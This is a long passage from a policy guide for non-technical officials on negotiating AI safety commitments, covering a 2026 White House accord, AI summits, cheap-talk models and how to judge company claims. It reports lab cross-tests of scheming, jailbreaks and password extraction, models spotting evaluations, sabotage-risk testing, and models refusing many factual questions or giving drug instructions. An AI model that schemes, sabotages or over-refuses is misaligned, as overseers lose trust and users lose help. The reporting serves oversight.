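A lawyer or financier would recognise this structure, since large companies check their accounts in a similar way. Nearly all the technical difficulty is in the first layer, because the other three depend on what counts as a working control, and a one-page text has little room to explain what qualifies. *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that, the day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The accord sets no test for when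 a company must halt a rollout.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If no official brings a draft to those meetings, the companies will keep writing the text after the signing. According to the accord, it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

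Trump and six executives signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* also shows Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD at the table, but she did not sign either. The lunch therefore produced a text that most of the leading American AI developers could accept, but it did not bind the attendees who hadn't signed or the rest of the industry.

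Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company can break a moral obligation without going to court.

### What the draft left out

On the same day, a group of senators tried to pass a bill very different from the accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the two.

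| Question | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government get access before release? | No provision | Yes, at least 45 days before |
| Must companies report incidents to the government? | No provision | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
| Who sets the standards? | The companies, in regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
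| Can anyone enforce them? | No | Yes |

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, stopped the bill by objecting to it. He argued that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to address the growing number of state AI laws. Cruz said he was still working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader and a Democratic senator, so a law could still pass later, but the companies could sign the accord that day with no law ready to follow it.

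An official who didn't understand how AI models work could still have noticed every difference in the table, such as the fact that only one text mentions access. But judging whether 45 days is long enough to test a model takes technical expertise.

This looks like the weakest position in the Romer and Rosenthal example, because companies were drafting and no law was likely to follow at once. But the comparison works only if the government wanted something stricter than the companies did. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber and colleagues). If he wanted roughly what the companies wanted, an official might have written much the same document. Someone who wants stricter rules would then have more reason to object to the government's aims than to who wrote the draft.

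The industry may also have been planning beyond that day's Senate session. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that its leaders were already preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. A company that expects stricter legislators next year has a reason to get a mild text signed now, hoping it becomes the starting point for a law.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

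The accord named nobody to supervise it. Trump suggested on the day that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would choose someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. Five days later he announced the task force under Jay Clayton, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. The official biographies of Clayton and the three officials who lead it with him give the following careers:

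| Official | Post in late 2026 | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutor in New York |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Lawyer in private practice and the Senate, solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Technology executive, including chief business officer of Uber |
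| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing | Managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

All four have law degrees, and Clayton also has a degree in engineering.

The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. This guest list is much wider than the lunch's, but the companies had already signed the text. People who join at this stage can comment on how to carry out the four layers but will find it harder to add another.

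The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter started a 120-day period for its work, which ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that date. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those that have civilian uses but also military or harmful ones), and the control of models and accountability for them.

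Commissioning that study is a sensible way for officials to fill gaps in their knowledge. But it would have been more useful before the lunch, when the advisers' findings could still have affected which promises the government asked for.

The task force also told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Incident reporting was in Warner's bill but not in the accord. The government asked for it about two weeks after the signing, when it could no longer withhold the president's signature to get it.

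On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. The White House then published dates for the promises. Stan lists them:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with a timeline, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
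| Adopt "minimum internal standards" for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These dates improve on the September text, which had none. On 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed the deadline. The accord gave journalists and legislators nothing this definite to ask about.

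The wording still leaves companies a lot of room. A company can hire an auditor in December and receive the first report in 2028, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The third promise is only to announce a timeline, so a company can keep it by announcing a very slow one. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own minimum. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee meets in June could say that it had aimed for January.

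Lawyers are trained to notice phrases like these, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain why the wording stayed in the text. Perhaps the officials chose not to press the companies, or the companies would not have agreed to anything firmer.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

Speed is one of the best arguments for the accord. According to the published account, the companies signed about a week after the dinner conversation. Congress had been debating AI laws for years without passing a comprehensive one, and the companies' models had just broken into outside systems. If the accord leads a company to set up an internal safety team in December, the team will exist sooner than most bills could have required.

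The accord's signers also included rivals. Amodei has been one of the most prominent people calling for slower AI development, while Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from those calls. Getting both to accept outside audits and board oversight has some value, because neither can now easily call such checks unreasonable. But rivals agree more easily when the text is mild. The signers disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start" (Basu), and Zuckerberg used nearly the same words. Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

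Defenders can also argue that the accord gives legislators something to build on. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, told reporters that he saw the meeting as "getting the process started". He imagined the industry working out what rules it could operate within, and then some kind of certification, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. The accord's sentence about future laws fits this view, and a legislator could turn the four layers into a bill fairly quickly. The signatories would also find it harder to oppose a law that required what they had already promised.

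The main criticism of the accord is that it has no penalties and nobody to enforce it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for enormous stock market launches would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust them to, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." An official shouldn't rely on that, even if it's true, because executives leave and their successors have to keep the promise too.

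Critics could add that a voluntary text can delay a compulsory one. Asked outside the White House about regulation, Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and did not commit to writing any legislation. The accord gave him something to cite, but he might have opposed legislation anyway, so his answer doesn't prove that the accord made a law less likely.

As of December 2026, the criticism of the accord seems stronger than the defence. Nobody disputes that the companies can ignore the text without a fine, and the December dates didn't change that. The defence depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as a useful audit report or a law based on the four layers. If either arrives in 2027, the accord will look much better. Whether it counts as regulatory capture is a separate question, which depends on who gained from the text and how.

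### How hosts changed the subject of the AI summits

The importance of choosing the question is even clearer at international meetings, because the host country writes the title, the programme and usually the first draft of the declaration. Four governments have taken turns leading a series of global AI summits, South Korea jointly with Britain, and each chose a different subject.

| Summit | Host's title | Main subject | Some of what came out of it |
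|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Serious risks from frontier models, including misuse and loss of control | A declaration by 28 countries and the European Union |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, together with innovation and inclusion | Promises by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, jobs, innovation, trust and global governance | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
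| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development, access and economic benefits | Promises by companies to share data on AI use and test models in more languages |

At the Bletchley summit, Britain asked how the most advanced AI models could cause a catastrophe. It invited China despite objections from some British politicians, and both China and the United States signed the declaration. But more than 100 civil society groups and experts complained in an open letter that the summit was held behind closed doors and left out the workers and communities AI would affect most.

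The Seoul summit kept safety on the agenda but added two other themes. It also produced the series' clearest example of a useful deadline. The 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in France, they would publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Several had published nothing as that date approached. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in early February 2025, within days of the Paris meeting. The timing suggests that the deadline helped, though they might have published eventually without it.

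At the Paris summit, France treated safety as one topic among many. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain had set the agenda at Bletchley 15 months earlier, but in Paris it could only decide whether to sign a text that someone else had drafted.

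India organised the New Delhi programme around seven themes, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of them alongside subjects such as science, skills and access to computing power. This was a reasonable choice for a host whose citizens may have more to lose from missing out on AI than from a rogue model. The companies' promises changed with the agenda. After promising in Seoul to deal with intolerable risks, they promised in New Delhi to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages.

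The hosts were only one cause of this drift. A new US administration took office in January 2025, competition with China intensified, and poorer countries wanted a larger share of the agenda. A British summit in 2025 would probably have looked different from Bletchley too. Still, each host could choose what to put in the title, and that choice required no technical expertise.

Britain now wants to return the agenda to human control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the beneficial use of AI.

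The proposal has a clear question, and the host is writing it early. The guest list is the difficult part, because the G20 normally works by consensus. As with the three companies in the earlier example, a text that every member must sign can be only as strict as the most reluctant member will accept. According to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), Trump said in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Britain could instead open the compact to any country willing to sign a stronger version. But without the United States, the compact would lack the government with the most direct power over the leading American developers.

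Britain may also be giving up some of its leverage. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This order makes diplomatic sense because other countries may not want to sign up to one country's existing law, but it leaves the companies with less to fear in Britain if the talks produce nothing. The government could reduce this risk by publishing a draft bill before the summit and promising to introduce it by a fixed date, whether or not the G20 agrees.

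### A procedure for an official

An official with no technical background can prepare a meeting with AI companies in five steps.

1. Write the question in one sentence before speaking to any company. "How do we make AI safe?" is too broad, and will attract a statement of principles. "What will each company do in the first 24 hours after its model enters a system it was not supposed to reach?" forces participants to name an action and a person responsible for it. A technical adviser can say whether 24 hours is realistic.

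2. Invite people who will object, and do it before there is a text to sign. For a meeting about AI hacking, they might include an organisation that a model has broken into, a smaller developer, a critic of voluntary agreements and a legislator with a rival bill. Ask each of them for a short written objection to the draft. They may know about problems that neither the official nor the large companies would raise.

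3. Write the first draft, and keep control of later versions. The official can start with a plain list of who must do what, and leave gaps where a technical definition belongs. Ask at least two competing companies and one outside specialist to suggest wording for each gap, then compare the answers. Record who asked for every change. If a company offers a complete draft of its own, treat it as a comment on the government's version.

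4. Put a date on each promise, and make it the date by which the useful thing exists. "Hire an auditor by 31 December" should come with a second date for the auditor's first report. Remove phrases such as "aim to" unless there is a good reason for them. Allow enough time before the signing for people to read the draft and propose changes, even if that means moving the photograph with the president.

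5. Publish the text, with the names of those who signed and those who attended without signing. The White House did publish the accord on the day of the lunch, though only after Trump had taken reporters' questions about it. That was still better than its handling of the August framework for testing models, which it kept private. Publishing a draft a week before the meeting would be better still, because outside specialists could then point out for nothing what the official has missed.

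## Testing technical claims that officials cannot check themselves

During talks, companies make claims about their AI systems, and officials often have to respond before anyone outside the company can test those claims. A company might say that its new model is safe to release, or that a proposed safeguard would make the model useless. The company knows more than the official about both questions and has a stake in the answers. The official can still learn something from the company's claims, and economists and philosophers have worked out roughly how much.

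### Whom officials rely on now

There is little good evidence on what officials know about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, which predate almost every model now in use. It calls for more research into where policymakers feel least prepared and why their knowledge has gaps. In March 2026, 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered an anonymous poll. Most used AI in their work, but confusion remained about how to regulate it and who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

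Some legislators learn about unfamiliar subjects from AI companies' products. KMUW (2026) reported that Kansas lawmakers used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for quick background, or to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. One lawmaker used AI to help write his remarks for a meeting about AI. A legislator who asks a chatbot about an AI bill is consulting the product of a company that the bill might regulate, although the chatbot's answers may be fair.

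Campaigners are another source of information. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. ControlAI's later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counted 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians and not just their staff. The group was also asking them to support a campaign statement. These accounts show that an advocacy group can brief parliamentarians directly, but they are weak evidence about what parliamentarians in general know, because they cover only people who agreed to a meeting.

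Dickinson cites the law professor Gary Marchant's view that agencies turn to experts in the industry they regulate partly because they lack experts of their own. An official's advisers will therefore often have a stake in the answer, and it helps to know how much that stake limits what they reveal.

### How much an interested expert will reveal

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both of them. Nobody can check the message, and there is no penalty for lying. Economists call this "cheap talk".

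Suppose the risk from an AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The official wants the rule's strictness to equal the risk, while the company wants it to be 0.1 lower. If the risk is 0.6, the official wants a strictness of 0.6 and the company wants 0.5.

The company can't credibly report its exact risk. If the official believed whatever it said, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. An official who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would subtract 0.2, and soon the official could learn nothing from the reports.

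A company can be truthful if its message is vaguer. Suppose it says only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The official then sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" (0 to 0.7) and 0.85 for "above" (0.7 to 1). A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants a rule of 0.6, halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A company with a lower risk prefers 0.35 and one with a higher risk prefers 0.85, so both tell the truth.

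The cut-off has to be 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, the official would set 0.25 or 0.75. A company with a risk of 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it would falsely say "below". In general, if the company wants rules laxer by b, a cut-off c works only when the company's ideal rule at c is halfway between the official's two choices:

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.5 + 2b

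When the gap b is 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1, so every company says "below" and the official learns nothing. Smaller gaps can allow more than two messages. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes, shows that N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At a gap of 0.1, the expression equals 1.2 for three messages, so the company can credibly send at most two.

| How much laxer the company wants the rule | Most informative message | Rule the official sets | Official's average error |
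|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, or above 0.87 | 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | Below or above 0.7 | 0.35 or 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | Below or above 0.9 | 0.45 or 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing credible | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At a gap of 0.1, an official who listens to the company has an average error of about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for one who ignores everything companies say. But the official learns less from a company's reassurance than from its warning, because "below 0.7" covers more than twice as wide a range as "above 0.7". So an official can usually take a company more seriously when it says its own model is dangerous than when it says the model is safe.

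The literal meaning of the words doesn't matter in this model. Dean points out that the sender could use the names of football teams instead. An official should therefore pay attention to when companies use a phrase. If every developer calls every model it releases "safe", the official learns only that the developer has decided to release it.

Officials can also learn more by asking about subjects where the company's interests are close to the government's. Both want to stop foreign hackers from stealing a model's files, so a company's advice on preventing theft is probably quite reliable. Its advice on whether the government should be able to delay a launch is much less reliable.

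Risk can't be reduced to a single number, and officials rarely know how far the rule a company wants is from the rule the risk justifies. They may even be wrong about which is stricter. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the two companies have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Both companies mainly sell closed models and stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, so they may want a stricter rule on open models than the risk justifies. The warning may still be right, but the companies aren't speaking against their own interest.

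### When rivals make up for an official's ignorance

Officials are in a better position if someone can check the companies' claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which a company can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies what happens when interested parties give a decision-maker verifiable information.

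They find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing sources. Suppose ten companies have models that fail a safety test at different rates, from 1% to 10%, and each can publish its true rate or stay silent. If the official assumes that a silent company has the average rate, 5.5%, the five companies with lower rates will publish. The silent companies now average 8%, so those at 6% and 7% publish too. This continues until only the company at 10% has nothing to gain from publishing, and the official can infer its rate from its silence.

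This works only if the official knows that the test exists and takes a company's silence about the result as a sign that it was bad. Milgrom and Roberts find that when an official lacks this knowledge, competition between interested parties isn't generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. If a company then leaves out a damaging result, an opponent will supply it, and even an unsophisticated official can reach the right decision by listening to both.

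AI companies meet the first condition, verifiability, only in part. An official can have someone check the date of a test, the number of attempts or the name of an outside reviewer. Nobody can yet do the same for a claim that a model will never act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic researchers, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature". A rival also can't reveal a damaging fact it doesn't know. Rivals can test a released model, but they rarely have access to an unreleased one or to its developer's internal warnings.

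AI companies' interests conflict on some subjects but not others. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for customers, and their leaders plainly don't get along. But Fortune (2026) reported in March that both had publicly supported self-regulation by the industry. By August, all the frontier companies had signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). They still disagree on some aspects of regulation. Some labs have asked for clearer federal rules, while Anthropic has urged stronger safeguards as models improve (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). For each claim, an official should therefore look for someone with an interest in disputing it.

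| Company's claim | Who has a reason to challenge it | Who probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Our new model is safe to release | A rival that could lose customers to it | The company's investors |
| Open-weight models are too dangerous | A developer of open-weight models | Another closed developer |
| Government testing would delay us too much | An independent testing group, or an organisation that an AI model has hacked | Most other developers |

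The bottom row is the hardest for an official who has invited only AI companies, because they may all say the same thing and the official may mistake this for a consensus. *A model of expertise* (2001) examines a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if their biases are opposite. In that case, letting them rebut each other may bring out everything they know. A convenor can do this with little effort by giving each side a copy of the other's written answer and asking for a one-page reply.

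*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* is about experts who must first decide whether to gather information. Each may gather less when others are involved. A decision-maker can therefore sometimes do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others are biased in the opposite direction. An AI company might likewise spend less on an expensive safety study if it expects a rival's findings to weaken the effect of its own. A convenor can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which tests every company will run.

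### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Sometimes the experts disagree. Suppose a company's head of safety says a new model is safe to release, while an outside tester says it could help a beginner break into a hospital's network. The official can't repeat either person's work. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert, and suggests five sources of evidence.

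**Their arguments.** Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which a novice can't assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can. Much of this dispute would be esoteric, but the official can still see whether each side answers the other. If the tester answers each of the company's points and the company never answers the tester's, this suggests that the tester knows more. Suppose the tester says that the company turned off the model's internet access during the test, and the head of safety replies by describing the size of the safety team. The official doesn't need to understand hacking to notice that the reply doesn't address the point. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because a witness can get both from coaching, and companies can afford a lot of it.

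**Agreement from other experts.** The official might ask ten more people and count how many agree, but the count can mislead. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 50% chance the model is safe, and then an expert calls it safe. This expert calls 80% of safe models safe, but also 40% of unsafe ones. The expert is twice as likely to call the model safe if it is, so the official's estimate should rise to 67%. If a second expert with the same accuracy examined the model separately and also called it safe, the estimate should rise to 80%.

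But if the second expert only read the first one's report and tends to agree with it whether it is right or wrong, the estimate should stay at 67%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first expert. In AI, five companies may cite the same benchmark, and several academics may rely on the developer's published results. The official should ask each supporter what they tested themselves. Someone who ran no test can still add evidence by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and finding none.

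**Appraisals by other experts, including credentials.** A doctor's licence shows that other doctors judged the holder competent. AI safety testing has no equivalent licence, and a doctorate in machine learning doesn't prove that someone can tell whether a model would help a hacker. Officials can learn more by asking a government testing body, such as UK AISI or its American counterpart, whether it would trust the tester with this kind of work. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement between experts, so they have the same weakness as counting how many experts agree. If a whole field is mistaken, its members will still rate each other highly.

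Evidence of an expert's **interests and biases** may be the easiest kind for a lawyer or financier to use. Goldman cites a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies choosing to study more promising drugs could explain some of the difference, but it is large enough to make the sponsor worth knowing.

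In the hospital dispute, the head of safety may own shares in the company. The tester may want a contract from it, work for a rival, or depend on donors who worry about AI. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money. That warning applies to AI safety researchers as well as companies, so the official should ask both sides the same questions about funding.

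**Track records.** Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. An ordinary person today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular date in 2130, but anyone standing there on that date will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can recognise the expertise. The official could compare what the company said before its last three releases with what happened afterwards. If it said each time that outsiders couldn't get round its safety filters, and hackers did so within a week, its next assurance deserves less weight.

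AI companies release models so often that they can build up a useful track record within a year. Track records are much less helpful for judging the risk of rare disasters. A company that has never caused one may be careful or lucky, and officials can't tell from three uneventful releases whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

Goldman describes the prospects for novices as "decidedly mixed". Using his criteria also takes some knowledge. An official may not recognise that a smooth reply missed the point, or that two experts learned their views from the same person. The criteria seem most reliable when several of them favour the same expert. If the outside tester has the better record, has no stake in the result and gave answers that the company never rebutted, the official has a good reason to delay the release even without understanding the attack.

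### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned by testing each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to the arrangement Milgrom and Roberts recommend. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

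OpenAI (2025) reported results in four areas:

- Claude did well at following its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while users tried to trick it into revealing the password. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores.
- Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.
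- When asked factual questions designed to catch it out, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more.
- In tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people to pursue a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to go along with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Rivalry produced information here, because each company published faults in the other's products that the other might have described more gently.

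The details also show why an official should read more than a summary. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to be resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's own report gives more mixed results. In one jailbreak test, Claude did better with reasoning switched off, and Opus 4 also schemed less without reasoning. In another jailbreak test, Claude seemed weaker than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. An official who saw only the first scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was safer.

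OpenAI warned against sweeping claims and direct comparisons. Each company knew its own models better than its rival's. In one set of tests, OpenAI tried prompts on Claude that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude's good scores didn't rule out weaknesses that a new attack on Claude might have found. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

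For a government, timing was an even bigger limitation. The companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. An official deciding whether to object to a release would have needed the results months earlier. The exercise also depended on the companies' willingness to cooperate. According to Techzine, Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute that both companies called unrelated to the tests. Two rivals may also test each other leniently, because each expects the other to treat it the same way.

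A government body doesn't have that problem. UK AISI tested three Anthropic models for signs that they would sabotage AI research and found none. Its testers disguised the test well enough that the models couldn't reliably tell its ordinary tasks from real use, although the scenarios designed to tempt them remained somewhat recognisable. Officials should probably use company cross-tests to find questions that a body like UK AISI can then investigate in its own evaluation before a model is released.

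### Eight questions for a company

An official can ask the following questions without technical training. Each requires an answer that someone could later check, which moves the conversation away from claims that no one can verify.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What result would have stopped the release? | A specific threshold, in a document that predates the test | "We look at safety holistically." |
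| How many times did the model try each task, and with what tools? | A number for each task, a list of tools and the success rate | "We tested it extensively." |
| Which tests did you run but leave out of this report? | A list, with a reason for each omission | "We included the most relevant results." |
| Is the version you tested the one you will release? | The version tested, what changed afterwards and which tests the company repeated | "They are essentially the same." |
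| Who outside the company checked this, and what could they see? | A named reviewer, a description of their access and a copy of their criticisms | "We work with leading experts." |
| Who inside the company objected, and why? | The substance of the objection and how managers dealt with it | "The whole team supports the launch." |
| How did you check whether the model knew it was in a test? | The method, how often the model seemed to know and how its behaviour changed | "Our tests are very realistic." |
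| What could happen in the next six months that would show you were wrong? | A specific event, with a date and a person who will look for it | "We will keep monitoring the situation." |

The most useful question is probably what test result would have stopped the release. If no result would have, the test had no influence on the decision, however well the company ran it. It also matters when the company set its threshold, because a company that picks one after seeing the score can always pass.

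A company can answer the question about outside checks well by publishing reviewers' criticism alongside its own conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of a catastrophe caused by the company's models acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Officials can read what the reviewers disputed before deciding how much to rely on the company's conclusion.

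Officials do better to send their questions in writing a week before the meeting and ask for written answers. This gives the company's engineers time to find the facts and removes the advantage of a confident speaker. The official can then show the answers to a technical adviser or, with permission, to a competitor. It helps to ask the competitor, "What would you want to know if another company told you this?", because its engineers know where the weak points usually are.

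A company's representative may reply vaguely because they don't know the answer or because the details may help attackers, so a vague reply doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The official can offer the company a second chance to reply and a confidential way to do it, for example through the government's testing body. If the company still gives no answer, the official should record that and assume that the answer would have been unfavourable. The official should tell every company about this rule beforehand, since it encourages disclosure only if companies know about it.

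## Deciding who writes the technical standards

An AI company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities commits it to very little until someone specifies the test and the passing score. Officials without technical training will have to let other people write most of that specification, but they can still decide who writes it, who may object to the draft and what happens if the writers don't finish.

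### Five arrangements

A company can write its own standard, as the leading developers do in their published safety frameworks and as the White House accord's "minimum internal standards" seem to allow. Companies can also write one together, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. Formal standards organisations, such as ISO internationally and CEN and CENELEC in Europe, run expert committees with written rules for comments and votes. A government can instead appoint independent experts to draft a code, or have an agency such as NIST write the standard.

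| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who can object | Speed | Who pays | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's internal standard | Its own staff | Its managers and board, and outsiders if it publishes the text | Weeks or months | The company | It sets a bar it already clears, and can lower it later |
| Industry body | Staff of member companies | Other members | Months | Members, through fees and staff time | The text goes only as far as the most reluctant member |
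| Formal standards organisation | Experts, many of them sent by their employers | Committee members and national standards bodies | Years | Participants, who cover their own time and travel | It arrives late, and people who can afford to attend shape it |
| Independent experts under public authority | Chairs the government appoints | Anyone the government admits to the process | About a year | The government, plus participants' time | Companies refuse to sign, or lobby to weaken each draft |
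| Public agency | Agency staff | Anyone, during a public comment period | A year or more | Taxpayers | The agency lacks the knowledge and defers to someone who has it |

A deadline of two or three months leaves time only for a standard written by a company or an industry body. An official who wants one of the slower arrangements has to start before a crisis, or accept a company's text as a stopgap with an end date.

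### How a value choice hides in a measurement

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems with writing rules for AI. Governments have a "technical deficit" because they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. But relying on industry standards creates a "democratic deficit" because many of the decisions in those standards are about values and are made by people nobody elected. Clark works at Anthropic, so he is partly arguing against letting his own industry set its own rules. However, the proposed remedy, private regulators licensed by governments, would still leave much of the work to private firms.

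A single clause in a technical standard often covers both a technical question and a question about values, which makes the two harder to keep apart. For example, recruiting comparable groups of volunteers for a trial takes technical knowledge, but expertise in machine learning doesn't help much in deciding how much extra danger the public should accept.

Suppose a committee proposes that a developer may release a model if an uplift trial finds "no statistically significant increase" in how often novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for making a biological weapon. The trial compares equal-sized groups with and without the model. The true success rate is 10% without the model and 20% with it, so the model doubles a novice's chances.

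By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Whether the trial catches this model depends heavily on the number of volunteers:

| Volunteers in each group | Approximate difference needed to fail the model | Chance that the model passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 percentage points | 71% |
| 100 | 10 percentage points | 49% |
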